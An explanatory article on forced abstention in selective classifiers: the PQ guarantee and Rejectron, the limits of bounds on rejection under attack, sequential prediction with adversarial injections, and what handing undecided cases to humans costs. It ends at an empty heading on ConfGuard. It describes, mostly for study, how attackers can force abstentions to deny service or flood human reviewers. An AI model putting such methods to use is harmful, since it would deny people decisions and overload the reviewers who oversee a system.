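# Forced abstention: when an attacker can make a machine-learning system decline to decide, and what handing decisions to humans costs

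## Why a classifier would decline to answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as normal and abnormal lung scans or explicit and harmless images. Most classifiers return an answer for every input. A selective classifier can also abstain, which means it gives no prediction and something else has to decide the case. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

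The use of abstention to defend against attackers is newer. Some learning algorithms now have a proof that they will make few mistakes even on inputs an attacker picks, but the proof depends on letting the algorithm abstain. It usually sets no fixed limit on how often the algorithm abstains under attack. An attacker who cannot make such a system err may therefore still be able to make it abstain (forced abstention), whether to deny service or to overwhelm the people who handle the undecided cases.

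A selective classifier has two parts, an ordinary classifier h and a set S of inputs that the system will answer. It returns h(x) if an input x is in S and abstains otherwise. Researchers also call abstaining on x "rejecting" x, which implies only that a prediction there may be unreliable, not that the input is bad.

### Training inputs and the inputs met in use

Learning theory treats inputs as random draws. A system's training inputs come from a distribution P, and the inputs it receives in use come from a distribution Q. Textbook results assume that P and Q are the same, which is often false. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained before 2019 to spot abnormal lung scans. Its training data held no COVID cases, so it might miss them later. That shift was accidental, but their other example is deliberate. Spammers keep producing new variations of explicit images to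 get past filters, and some simply lay a large coloured rectangle over the picture. Much research on robust classifiers deals with changes too small for a person to notice, and defences against such changes offer no assurance against the rectangle.

Total variation distance measures how far apart P and Q are, from 0 to 1. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event, and it is 1 when they have no inputs in common. Suppose that 80% of the training photos show daytime scenes and 20% show night, that the split in use is even, and that the two sets of photos differ in no other way. The distance is then 0.3, so someone could turn a sample from P into a sample from Q by swapping 30 photos in every hundred. An attacker who can replace a tenth of the inputs can therefore move Q at most 0.1 away from P, while one who controls all of them can move it any distance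 up to 1.

The VC dimension, d, of the class of classifiers that the algorithm searches is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules on a line of the form "yes above some threshold" can label a single point either way, but no threshold gives "yes" to the lower of two points and "no" to the higher, so their d is 1. Intervals on a line, with "yes" inside and "no" outside, can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points yes, no, yes, so their d is 2. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) explains that a class is learnable in the standard sense exactly when d is finite, and that d also governs how many examples the learner needs. If some rule in the class is exactly right, the error falls roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of training examples, but only if inputs keep coming from P, so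 that Q equals P.

### Why a classifier forced to answer will fail

When Q can be anything, two separate problems arise, even if some rule in the class is exactly right and the correct label of an input never changes between training and use.

The first reason to decline is that the training data may not settle the answer. Suppose a laboratory wants to learn the range of temperatures at which a reagent works, and the true range is a single interval. In training, the reagent worked at 12, 15 and 21 degrees and failed at 4 and 30. Every interval that fits these results includes 12 to 21 degrees and excludes temperatures of 4 and below or 30 and above. Between 4 and 12, and between 21 and 30, intervals that fit can disagree. At 25 degrees, for example, the interval from 10 to 23 gives "no" and the interval from 10 to 28 gives "yes". A classifier that must answer will pick one. If every input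 in use is 25 degrees, the classifier will be either always right or always wrong, and the laboratory cannot tell which from the training data.

With thousands of measurements, the two open stretches become narrow and P rarely produces an input in either, which is why ordinary learning theory can ignore them. But all of Q's inputs can fall inside a stretch, however narrow it is. In the extreme case, P and Q share no inputs at all. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) studies systems that learn to act by imitating an expert, and notes that with no overlap even infinite training data cannot determine what the expert would do in the new situations. In the reagent case, a selective classifier can abstain on the two open stretches and answer elsewhere, and it then makes no mistakes whatever Q is.

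The second problem can arise with ordinary inputs, because almost every learned classifier gets some of them wrong. Suppose it errs on one input in a thousand drawn from P. An attacker who finds one of those inputs can send it repeatedly, raising the error rate in use from 0.1% to 100%. Reducing the error on P to one in a million makes the search longer but doesn't change the outcome. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that something similar can happen without an attacker, when a new disease produces many similar scans. Each scan might look normal on its own, so that only the cluster is suspicious.

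Many selective classifiers fail for the same reason. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this on handwriting, using eight lowercase letters with 7,000 training images of each. Half of their test set was honest letters. For the other half, they took the first image of each letter that a trained classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies of it, changing one pixel slightly in each copy. They ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns during training when to abstain. On honest letters, its error rate was 0.02% and it rejected about 21% of inputs. On the attacked test set, they report an error rate of 76.78%, while rejections rose only to 24%. (The 76.78% presumably describes the planted copies alone, since SelectiveNet almost never got the honest half wrong.) SelectiveNet fixes its set S before any test input arrives, so if it confidently misclassifies an image, it also confidently misclassifies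 the 3,000 near-identical copies.

A better detector of suspicious inputs might sometimes fix this, but detectors have a poor record. Goldwasser and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten proposed detectors and got past all of them. A more promising remedy is to give the algorithm the unlabeled test inputs before it decides where to abstain, so that it can detect large groups of near-identical inputs.

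Now suppose that every training measurement of the reagent was a failure. The working range, if there is one, must lie in a single gap, either between two neighbouring failures or beyond the outermost ones, but the data don't show which. A laboratory that tolerates up to k mistakes can look at the whole batch of test temperatures, abstain on every gap that holds more than k of them, and answer "no" everywhere else. It can only be wrong about temperatures in the gap that contains the working range. If it abstains on that gap, it makes no mistakes, and if it answers there, it makes at most k, because the gap holds at most k test temperatures. This is true wherever the test temperatures came from. However, the argument doesn't limit the number of abstentions, which depends on how the test temperatures fall into the gaps and is therefore controlled by whoever supplies them.

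An alternative to abstention is to assume that P and Q are close by some measure. A long line of work on learning under shifting inputs uses this assumption to give guarantees for classifiers that always answer. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, object that no efficient procedure can check whether these distances are small. The assumption is even harder to justify when there is an attacker, who has every reason to break it.

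### The system that never answers

A system that abstains on every input is never wrong, but it is useless. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, met this problem when they asked for learners that never misclassify. Their learner produces a program that returns "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and they call it reliable if every "Yes" and every "No" is correct. A learner could meet this definition by ignoring its examples and always returning "I don't know", so they also required that, with high probability, the program return "I don't know" only rarely. Any guarantee for a selective classifier needs a similar requirement to rule out systems that always abstain.

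Their method keeps a list of every candidate rule that fits the examples and answers only when all the rules agree. In one of their illustrations, a program learns who counts as a dependent for income tax. It can handle nearly everyone and still return "I don't know" for an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. The laboratory that abstained between 21 and 30 degrees was following the same principle.

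The reliability requirement applies to every input, even if an attacker chooses them all, but the usefulness requirement applies only to inputs from the distribution that supplied the examples. An attacker who sent only remote descendants would always get "I don't know", and the program would still fully meet its definition. Rivest and Sloan's 1988 definition therefore already allows forced abstention, although they were not thinking about attackers.

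Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2019) note in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* that, for many simple classes, a learner that makes no mistakes cannot have high coverage, which is the share of inputs it answers. Rectangles in two or more dimensions are one such class, even when Q equals P. Later guarantees therefore allow a small rate of mistakes so that the learner can answer more inputs.

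The remaining choice is where to limit abstention. The reagent example rules out a fixed limit on Q, the distribution the system actually faces, because if all the test temperatures fall where the data don't determine the answer, a system that avoids mistakes has to abstain on nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues instead limit abstention on P, in what they call PQ learning. Klivans and colleagues compare this with a scheme in which the learner either answers a whole test set or refuses all of it, and there too the learner is required to answer when the test inputs come from the training distribution. Goel and colleagues require that their system rarely stop in its training environment. All three protect honest use in familiar conditions, but none sets an unconditional limit on abstention under attack.

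### What happens after an abstention

An abstention is not the end of the matter for whoever wanted a decision. What decides or acts next is the fallback, and there are four main kinds:

- Nothing happens. An unsorted message stays in the queue, or an unclassified photo stays online.
- The system takes a default action, such as blocking the photo. Goel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that has learned only on dry, sunny roads, meets a blizzard and pulls over.
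- A simpler controller takes over. A drone's learned pilot might give way to an autopilot that does little more than hold altitude.
- A human decides, which is called deferral. The scan goes to a radiologist, or the car returns control to its driver.

Real systems mix immediate responses with later review. Goldwasser and colleagues describe an image filter that has to respond at once, with a daily run that flags images the classifier declined to judge, so that the operator can inspect them and may block some. The harm from an abstention then depends on how much damage an image can do in a day.

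The theorems on selective classification leave out what happens after the system abstains. They count mistakes and abstentions, so an abstention that sends a scan to an idle specialist counts the same as one that sends it to a three-month backlog. The basic version of the framework by Goel and colleagues has the same gap. It adds up costs only until the system stops, so a car that halts in the fast lane would incur no further cost. Their second version has the expert take over when the system stops, and compares the cost of the whole journey with what it would have been if the expert had driven throughout. This rules out a system that steers into a hopeless position and then hands over control. But it assumes that the expert is available at that exact step and performs as well as ever, and whether this is true of real people is an empirical question.

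Abstention can also cause harm. A person whose scan or photo the system rejects may face delay or suspicion, and Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the system may reject some groups more often than others. They cite evidence that commercial systems for classifying gender from faces were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned people, probably because the training photos showed mostly light-skinned people. They say PQ learning is the wrong tool for this problem and advise collecting better data or, in some cases, not using machine learning at all.

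When an attacker can make a system abstain, the value of a bound on its mistakes depends on how easily the attacker can do so and how much harm each abstention does compared with a mistake. For a filter whose undecided messages can wait until morning, the bound is probably worth having, because a delay does little harm and a wrong answer may do a lot. For a car in a tunnel, the attacker may only want it to stop, and a proof that the car seldom errs before stopping would do little to protect the driver behind it.

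## What the guarantees bound and what they leave open

The PQ guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues combines two rates. A learner receives n labeled inputs from P and n unlabeled inputs from Q, and returns h and S, the two parts of a selective classifier. Its error rate on Q is the probability that an input from Q falls in S and h gets it wrong. Its rejection rate on P is the probability that an input from P falls outside S. The learner meets the guarantee if, whatever P and Q are,

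rejection rate on P + error rate on Q ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

and if the data it needs grows only moderately (polynomially) as ε and δ shrink. The rejection rate on Q, which is what an operator would notice during an attack, does not appear in the formula.

The guarantee assumes that an input has the same correct label in use as in training, and that some rule in the class gets every label right. A filter for illegal images can satisfy the first assumption because US law defines such images by their content alone, though a change in the law would break that assumption. The second matters most when there is an attacker. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that an attacker's test inputs need not come from any distribution, so something else has to tie their labels to the training labels.

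In this form of the guarantee, the attacker picks Q knowing the correct rule, the learning algorithm and P, but not the classifier that training will produce. Real attackers can often study or probe the finished classifier, so Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a version for an attacker who can see it.

### An attacker who sees everything

This version concerns a single batch of test inputs:

1. The learner trains h on n labeled inputs from P.
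2. Nature draws a batch of n honest test inputs, also from P.
3. The attacker, who knows the training data, the correct rule, h, the honest batch and the learner's code, replaces as many of the test inputs as they like with anything at all.
4. The learner sees the altered batch, without labels, and chooses S.

With probability at least 1 − δ, two bounds then hold for every batch that the attacker could have produced. The system gives wrong answers on at most a share ε of the altered batch, and S leaves out at most a share ε of the original honest batch, where

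ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

The algorithm, Rejectron, fits h to the training data. It then searches the class for another rule that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only disagreements on inputs it has not yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects every test input on which the two rules disagree and searches again, stopping when it finds no such rule.

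The bound on errors holds because the correct rule is in the class and matches h on the training data. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the batch, the search could have picked the correct rule and would not have stopped. The bound on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training input, and honest test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. A set S built in so few rounds is too simple to contain every training input and still miss many honest test inputs, unless the draw is unlucky.

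The bounds hold for all altered batches at once, so an attacker gains nothing by trying a thousand alterations of the same batch. The failure probability δ covers only the randomness in drawing the data.

If d is 10, n is 100,000 and δ is 0.01, the formula gives an ε of about 5.9%, so the system makes at most about 5,940 errors on the batch and rejects at most about 5,940 honest inputs. When nobody alters the test inputs, ordinary learning theory gives a much tighter bound on errors, about 0.18% for the same data, by a calculation in Kalai and Kanade (2021), *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can push errors plus rejections below a constant times √(d/n). Halving that total therefore takes about four times as much data. Bringing 5.9% down to 1% by the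 formula would take about 4.6 million training inputs and as many test inputs.

An operator can also tighten one bound by loosening the other. With the original 100,000 inputs, lowering the error bound to 1% raises the bound on false rejections to about 35%. The bounds are weaker for inputs that arrive after the learner has fixed S. With the same data and the standard setting, they are about 20% for errors on Q and 10% for rejections on P.

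All these figures assume that some rule in the class is exactly right. If the best rule gets 1% of labels wrong both in training and in use, the guarantee for Rejectron allows errors of up to 30% and rejections on P of up to 57%, even with unlimited data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that in the worst case no learner can get the sum of these two rates below about 3.5%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose bounds in the same situation could be 20% for rejections on P and 11% for errors, provided that the training distribution is of a known, well-behaved kind. The algorithm is also much faster than earlier ones for several classes of rules, but its guarantee still limits rejections only on the training distribution.

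### How far rejections can rise

Each input that the system rejects from the altered batch is either one the attacker altered or one from the original honest batch. S leaves out at most a share ε of the honest batch, so total rejections are at most ε plus the share of inputs that the attacker altered. False rejections are at most ε, whatever the attacker does to the other inputs.

The same reasoning works for distributions, with the total variation distance in place of the share of altered inputs:

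rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q.

The system rejects as rarely in use as in training when P and Q are the same, but the bound places no limit on how often it rejects when they share no inputs.

In the example with 100,000 inputs, the bounds on rejections are as follows:

| Share of the batch that the attacker alters | Most inputs the system may reject | Most honest inputs it may reject, as a share of the honest inputs left |
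|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| 40% | 45.9% | 9.9% |
| 90% | 95.9% | 59.4% |

If the attacker alters 40% of the batch, the theorem allows the system to reject about 46% of it. The last column rises because the bound on false rejections is a share of the whole batch. If the attacker alters 90%, only 10,000 honest inputs remain, and the system may reject 5,940 of them. The bound on errors is also a share of the whole batch, so in that attack a system could answer only a tenth of the batch, get more than half of those answers wrong, and stay within both bounds.

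Actual rejections can be far below the total variation bound. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on 100 equally common mushroom species to identify the edible ones. In use, its inputs come from only ten species, nine familiar and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, because 91 of the training species have disappeared and the other nine have become more common. But a system that answers on every familiar species rejects only the new one, which makes up 10% of the inputs. Changing the mix of familiar inputs increases the distance without necessarily forcing rejections, so an attacker who wants rejections does better to send inputs unlike anything in the training data.

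### Why no one can cap rejections under attack

A system that avoids mistakes may have to abstain on nearly everything an attacker sends, as the reagent example showed. A short calculation gives the number of errors a fixed cap on rejections would cause.

Suppose the attacker places a share q of the inputs where the training data does not determine the label, and where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. A system that rejects at most a share β of all inputs must answer at least q − β of these, and it can only guess. Half of its guesses will be wrong on average, so its expected error rate is at least

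(q − β)/2.

If the attacker controls 40% of the inputs and the system may reject only 10% of all inputs, it errs on at least 15% in expectation. With the same rejection limit, it errs on at least 45% if the attacker controls every input. To keep expected errors to 5.9% when the attacker controls 40% of the inputs, the system must reject at least 28% of all inputs.

A proof by Kalai and Kanade uses an example with only two possible inputs. The training data contains only the first. After training, half the inputs are the second, whose label was set by a coin toss. The training data holds no information about the toss, so no learning method can do better than guess that label.

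The factor of one half assumes that the attacker cannot tell which guesses are wrong. An attacker who knows both h and the correct labels can send only inputs that h gets wrong, if there are any. The error rate is then at least q − β, or 30% instead of 15% in the first example.

The argument does not apply where one label is much more likely than the other, because a system could guess the likelier label and usually be right. But an operator who wants protection against every attacker can't rely on such an imbalance. Montasser, who worked on the original theorem, writes in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) that the algorithm may abstain on "some (or perhaps even all)" of the test inputs.

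### The case for leaving them uncapped

The impossibility argument is also the best defence of the PQ guarantee. When the training data doesn't determine a label, the system must either abstain or guess, and the attacker may already know that the guess is wrong. Capping rejections would turn some abstentions into errors, which are worse in most settings where people consider abstention at all.

The guarantee also limits how many rejections an attacker can add, since each altered input raises the ceiling by at most one. In the example, an attacker who alters 1% of the batch can bring total rejections to at most 6.9%, regardless of how they choose the alterations or how much computing power they have. Kalai and Kanade prove a related result for a method that assigns a fixed loss to each abstention. Its total loss is at most slightly more than the loss from abstaining on exactly the inputs the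 attacker altered, even though the learner does not know which ones those are.

An attacker who can replace 40% of a system's inputs can also deny service in cruder ways, for example by replacing them with blank images. No classifier can recover the information that the original images contained. It seems unfair to count this loss of service as a failure of a learning algorithm that has kept both errors and false rejections low.

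Abstentions are also easier to notice than errors, because an operator can count them without knowing the correct labels. A sudden rise in abstentions can serve as an alarm. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar point about lung scans, where spotting a cluster of unusual cases could help doctors recognise a new disease, even if too late for the first patients.

These arguments defend the definition convincingly. A guarantee that must hold against every attacker cannot include a fixed cap on rejections, and protecting honest inputs is a sensible alternative. However, the limit of one extra rejection per altered input depends on the system judging inputs one at a time. If a learner must instead answer or refuse a whole test set, the basic definition allows it to refuse whenever Q differs from P. An attacker who alters a few inputs might then block answers to all of them. Klivans and colleagues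 prove that the two models are equivalent when learners must succeed for any training distribution, but that equivalence is about learning and does not make the two equally easy to disrupt. A "tolerant" version of the whole-set scheme reduces the problem by requiring an answer whenever P and Q are close in total variation distance, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues show that their method can meet this requirement.

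A system that acts over time has a similar weakness. The algorithm of Goel and colleagues compares its learned behaviour with a small set of alternatives that fit the expert's demonstrations equally well, and it stops as soon as one of them would act differently. Because one disturbed step could end a run, an attacker who changes one step in a thousand may stop every run without violating the guarantee.

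### Who bears the cost of a forced abstention

Even when each altered input can cause at most one rejection, the harm depends on who needed the answer and what the fallback does.

If the attacker sent the input for their own purposes, a rejection may be what the operator wants. A spammer who covers an explicit photo with a coloured rectangle wants the filter to classify it as harmless. If the filter abstains and the operator holds the photo back, the spammer gains nothing and honest users lose nothing from this. Honest users' photos may still be falsely rejected, but the theorem limits those rejections to a share ε of the batch. The guarantee handles this situation well, and the defenders' arguments fully apply to it.

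Other attackers alter inputs that honest people need answered. Suppose someone tampers with 40,000 of the 100,000 scans on a hospital network, each from a different patient. If the system rejects all 40,000, none of them counts as a false rejection, because the attacker altered them. The theorem still holds, even though 40,000 patients have no result. If the tampering destroyed the scans, better software would not help. But if a doctor could still read them, correct answers would be useful, and the PQ guarantee does not ensure that the system will answer even one. Montasser also studies learners that must answer every test input and proves limits on their errors, but these limits hold only against attackers restricted to a specified set of changes, such as small changes to each pixel.

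An attacker can also harm honest users without touching their inputs if everyone's rejected inputs go to the same fallback. Suppose moderators review every image that a filter declines to judge. Without an attack, the theorem allows the filter to send them up to about 5,900 images from a batch of 100,000. If an attacker alters 40% of the batch, the limit rises to about 46,000. The false-rejection bound still holds, so at most about 5,900 of those images are honest. But they share a queue with up to 40,000 altered images, and if the queue grows faster than the moderators can clear it, some honest users may wait a very long time.

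## How injected inputs can make the system reject honest ones

The PQ guarantee assumes that the attacker has not touched the training data. A system that keeps learning while in use can't rely on this. A spam filter that learns from yesterday's messages, for example, is learning partly from messages that spammers wrote. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, model this situation as a stream of T rounds. In each round:

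1. The attacker decides whether to inject an input.
2. If so, the attacker may send any input at all. If not, nature draws an honest input from a fixed distribution.
3. The learner sees the input, but not where it came from, and answers "yes", answers "no" or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The attacker can inject as often as they like and can base each choice on everything that has happened so far, but they must decide whether to inject before seeing the honest input that would otherwise arrive. Labels are always correct, even for injected inputs, and at least one rule in the class matches all of them.

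Like the PQ guarantee, the model counts mistakes on every input but abstentions only on honest ones:

combined error = wrong answers in all rounds + abstentions in honest rounds.

An abstention counts against the learner only if the input was honest. The learner never finds out which inputs were injected, so it cannot compute its own combined error, as Heinzler (2025) points out in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*. An operator who sees abstentions rise likewise cannot tell how many were on honest inputs.

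### How a correctly labeled input can do harm

For very simple rules, injected inputs do no harm. Suppose a reagent works above some unknown temperature. The learner is never wrong if it answers "yes" above any known success, answers "no" below any known failure, and abstains in between. Injected inputs have correct labels, so they can only narrow the temperature range where it abstains. The learner therefore abstains on an honest input only if that input is closer to the true threshold than every earlier honest input on the same side. Among n honest inputs, at most two are the closest on their side, so the chance that the latest is one of them is at most 2/n. Over a million rounds, this adds up to fewer than 30 charged abstentions on average.

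This cautious method fails for most other classes, including single intervals, where a learner that has seen only failures would have to abstain on every new temperature. To be useful, the learner must sometimes answer when unsure and learn from its mistakes. It decides when that risk is worth taking by using the history, which the attacker can add to.

Suppose now that the reagent works only within one range of temperatures and one range of acidity, which together form a rectangle. The method from Goel, Hanneke and colleagues tracks the smallest rectangle that contains all known successes. When a new trial falls outside it and the label is still undetermined, the learner counts the earlier trials whose temperature or acidity lies between the rectangle and the new trial. It answers "no" if there are at least m of these and abstains otherwise. Each wrong "no" makes the rectangle grow past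 at least m earlier trials in temperature or acidity. The rectangle can pass each trial at most once in each dimension, so the learner makes at most 2T/m mistakes over T trials.

Suppose m is 1,000, the true upper limit is 25 degrees, and the known successes go up to 20. An honest trial arrives at 26 degrees, with an acidity that is known to work. Of the earlier trials, 3,000 were between 20 and 26 degrees, but all had acidities far outside the known range, so their failures don't show whether temperature caused them. The learner answers "no", which is correct. If the attacker had first injected a successful trial at 24.9 degrees, and only 500 of the earlier trials were between 24.9 and 26, the learner would abstain. The injected input was correctly labeled and gave the learner accurate information, but it also left too few trials in the relevant range for the learner to answer.

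An honest input is attackable if an attacker could make the learner abstain on it by adding correctly labeled inputs to the other honest inputs in the history. A trial at 40 degrees is not attackable once 1,000 honest trials lie between 25 and 40 degrees, because correctly labeled inputs can never move the rectangle past 25 degrees. Only honest inputs near the true limits are attackable.

Honest inputs arrive in random order, so if at most a of any n honest inputs are attackable, the chance that the latest one is attackable is at most a/n. Charged abstentions therefore add up to about a × ln T, no matter how many inputs the attacker injects. Raising m reduces mistakes but makes more inputs attackable. The best m gives a combined error of about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of dimensions. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues get a similar rate for every class with VC dimension 1.

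### What the learner gains from knowing the honest distribution

A learner that knows the distribution of honest inputs can do much better. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues give a method that tracks the probability that k fresh honest inputs could still take every possible combination of labels under the rules that fit the history. The lower this probability is, the less remains to learn. For each new input, the learner works out what the probability would become under each label. If it would stay at or above 60% of its current value under both labels, the learner abstains. Otherwise, the learner answers with the label that would leave it higher, so a mistake cuts the probability by at least 40%.

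The learner starts with k equal to d and moves to a smaller k when the probability becomes negligible. Only a limited number of mistakes can occur before each move. Charged abstentions are also few, because an honest input rarely leaves the probability high under both labels. The learner makes O(d² log T) mistakes, meaning at most a constant times d² log T, and at most 6d charged abstentions in expectation.

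*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the bound on mistakes to O(d log T) by combining all values of k in one weighted sum. For T = 1,000,000 rounds and d = 10, the new bounds are about 480 mistakes and 2 expected charged abstentions, down from roughly 1,400 and 60.

Few operators know the honest distribution this well. The number of honest samples needed to estimate the relevant probabilities directly could grow like T raised to a multiple of d.

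### Why not knowing it costs √T

Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, prove that a learner without this knowledge cannot avoid a combined error of about √T, even if d is 1. Their proof describes a stream in which the learner adds about the same amount to its error whether it answers or abstains. With a million rounds, the stream works as follows.

The inputs are points in a branching tree. Each rule in the class corresponds to a path down from the top, and labels points on the path "yes" and all others "no". Two points on different branches can't both be "yes", and a point can't be "yes" if a point above it on the same branch is "no". So no pair of points can take all four combinations of labels, and d is therefore 1. The attacker picks a secret path 1,000 levels long, choosing one of 1,000 branches at random at each level.

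The stream has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each. The inputs in the first block are random draws from the 1,000 points just below the top, exactly one of which is on the path. Those in the second block are random draws from the 1,000 points just below that path point, and so on down the path.

The attacker also picks one block at random to be honest and injects all the others. The honest distribution is the one this block draws from. The learner receives the same inputs and labels whichever block is honest, so it cannot identify the honest one.

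Suppose a new point appears before the block's "yes" point has turned up. The block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest, so abstaining adds 0.001 to the expected combined error. Answering adds at least as much, because the learner is wrong with a probability of at least 1 in 1,000 as long as at least two points could still be the "yes" point. Finding the "yes" point in one block doesn't help the learner find it in the next. By the proof's conservative count, an average block has at least 200 such rounds. The expected combined error over 1,000 blocks is therefore at least 1,000 × 200 × 0.001, or 200, and in general at least about 0.2√T.

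A learner with access to the honest distribution could identify the honest block and abstain without penalty in all the others. The attacker in this proof can fix the whole stream in advance, without reacting to the learner.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) extends the argument to learners built to limit one kind of error more than the other. For example, a learner that keeps expected charged abstentions below 10 over a million rounds must make an average of at least 1,560 mistakes on some stream.

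### Learners for richer classes

Edelman and Goel also give a general method for learners that don't know the honest distribution. It uses a score, called a potential, that measures how much the history leaves undetermined. One example is learning half-planes, where the inputs are points on a plane and a straight line separates "yes" from "no".

For each pair of past points, the learner takes the rules that fit the rest of the history. It counts how many of three results these rules allow: the first point lies further towards the "yes" side, the second does, or they tie. The potential is the sum of these counts over all pairs.

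When a new point arrives, the learner computes how much each label would lower the potential. If neither would lower it by at least a set threshold, the learner abstains. Otherwise, it predicts the opposite of the label that would lower the potential most, so a wrong answer lowers the potential by at least the threshold. New pairs can add only about 1.5T² to the potential over the whole stream, which limits the number of mistakes. The geometry of half-planes limits the number of attackable points. With a threshold of about T^(4/3), mistakes and charged abstentions each number about T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million rounds, that is about 10,000 of each.

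Avrim Blum and others had shown earlier that an attacker can defeat any learner of half-planes that has to answer, by aiming correctly labeled injections all at a single test input. Edelman and Goel's learner could also fail on that input, but its combined error would hardly change as long as it answered the many injected inputs correctly or abstained on them.

Yu and Blanchard were the first to cover every class with a finite VC dimension, for attackers who fix their injections in advance. Their method runs many learners, each using a different selection of past rounds, and combines them to do nearly as well as a learner whose selection contains only honest rounds. Its balanced rate is about T^(3/4), or 31,600 for a million rounds. But the bound on charged abstentions also has a factor of d²(log T)^(5/3), which is about 80 even when d is 1. This raises the bound to about 2.5 million, more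 than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing at this scale.

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap in November 2026 with a combined error of O(√(dT)) against the same attackers. They also proved that this rate is the best possible for general classes, up to a constant factor. The number of mistakes times the number of abstentions counted as errors is roughly dT, so halving one doubles the other.

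Blanchard and colleagues get nearly the same dependence on T for linear classifiers, which include half-planes, when attackers react to the learner. Their bound on charged abstentions has an extra factor of about 16 million for half-planes over a million rounds, so Edelman and Goel's T^(2/3) result may still be more useful for streams of realistic length. It is still an open question whether every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable against such attackers. The new methods would also typically take time exponential in d, so they are more useful for showing how much error is unavoidable than as algorithms for operators to run.

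### What a thousand charged errors can mean

For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, or one charged error per thousand rounds. The √T rate leaves out constants and logarithms, which matter at this scale. For classes with a VC dimension of 1, Edelman and Goel's proof gives a minimum of about 200 charged errors. The method of Goel, Hanneke and colleagues has an upper bound of about 11,000 (7,400 mistakes and 3,700 charged abstentions).

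The bound also limits the number of errors, not their share of the honest inputs. If half of the million inputs are honest, 1,000 abstentions counted as errors affect 0.2% of them. In Edelman and Goel's stream, only 1,000 inputs are honest. A system that abstained in every round would never answer an honest user, yet its combined error would be exactly 1,000, in line with the √T rate.

Abstentions on injected inputs don't add to the system's combined error, even if an attacker injects 990,000 of the million inputs and the system sends them all to the fallback.

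Not penalizing abstention makes sense in some settings. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that predicts which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If it abstains, it waits for the program to reach the branch, so an attacker who forces it to abstain makes it no slower than a processor that makes no predictions. But when an image filter backed by human moderators abstains, a moderator has to review the image.

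### Who supplies the correct labels

The basic model also assumes that the correct label appears after every round. The processor gets this label automatically, because the program eventually takes one branch or the other. For scans or photos, a person usually has to provide it. A hospital that paid a radiologist to label every scan would have little use for the classifier, except perhaps to give a faster first answer.

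Some methods need fewer labels. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues note that their method for a known honest distribution works just as well if the learner sees no label after abstaining. Yu and Blanchard, and later Blanchard and colleagues, prove similar results for unknown distributions, with little or no loss in the rates. This helps when nobody reviews the rejected cases, but the learner must still find out whenever one of its answers was wrong. In practice, that means checking the cases it answered, which an operator would most like to leave alone. Limiting the learner's requests for help would not remove the need for these checks.

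Human labels also contain errors, and a single wrong label can permanently eliminate the correct rule. Heinzler studies the simplest case, a threshold on a line with a known honest distribution, where each label has the same fixed chance of being flipped. The learner waits until enough labeled inputs have landed in the middle third of the undecided stretch, as measured by the honest distribution. It then discards only the thresholds that fit those labels clearly worse than the best one does. Wherever injected inputs fall within the middle third, each update still removes about a third of the stretch with high probability, so they can't mislead the learner about how much of it has been ruled out.

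In expectation, the learner makes at most one more mistake than the correct rule would. Its charged abstentions grow only like (log T)², but the constants are large. If one label in ten is wrong, the bound for a million rounds is about 28,000 charged abstentions, compared with fewer than 30 for the method that trusts every label. Most of the increase comes from the waiting, since the bound is about 19,400 even with no wrong labels. Heinzler expects good bounds for richer classes to be much harder to prove.

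## Attacks that force abstention, and how well they work

Most systems in use abstain by a simpler rule than the learners just described. They score how uncertain or unusual each input is, and abstain when the score passes a threshold. To force an abstention, an attacker has to push the score over that threshold, for example with altered sensor readings, planted text or, for a driving system, an odd object at the roadside.

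Forcing an abstention is usually easier than causing an undetected error. To cause an undetected error, an attacker has to make the answer wrong while keeping the score that triggers abstention below its threshold. These aims conflict because the changes that move a prediction furthest also tend to make the input look strange. An attacker who only wants an abstention doesn't need to know the right answer and can exceed the threshold by any amount. Even a failed attempt to cause an error may deny service, because a system that detects the attempt abstains.

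### ConfGuard's two checks

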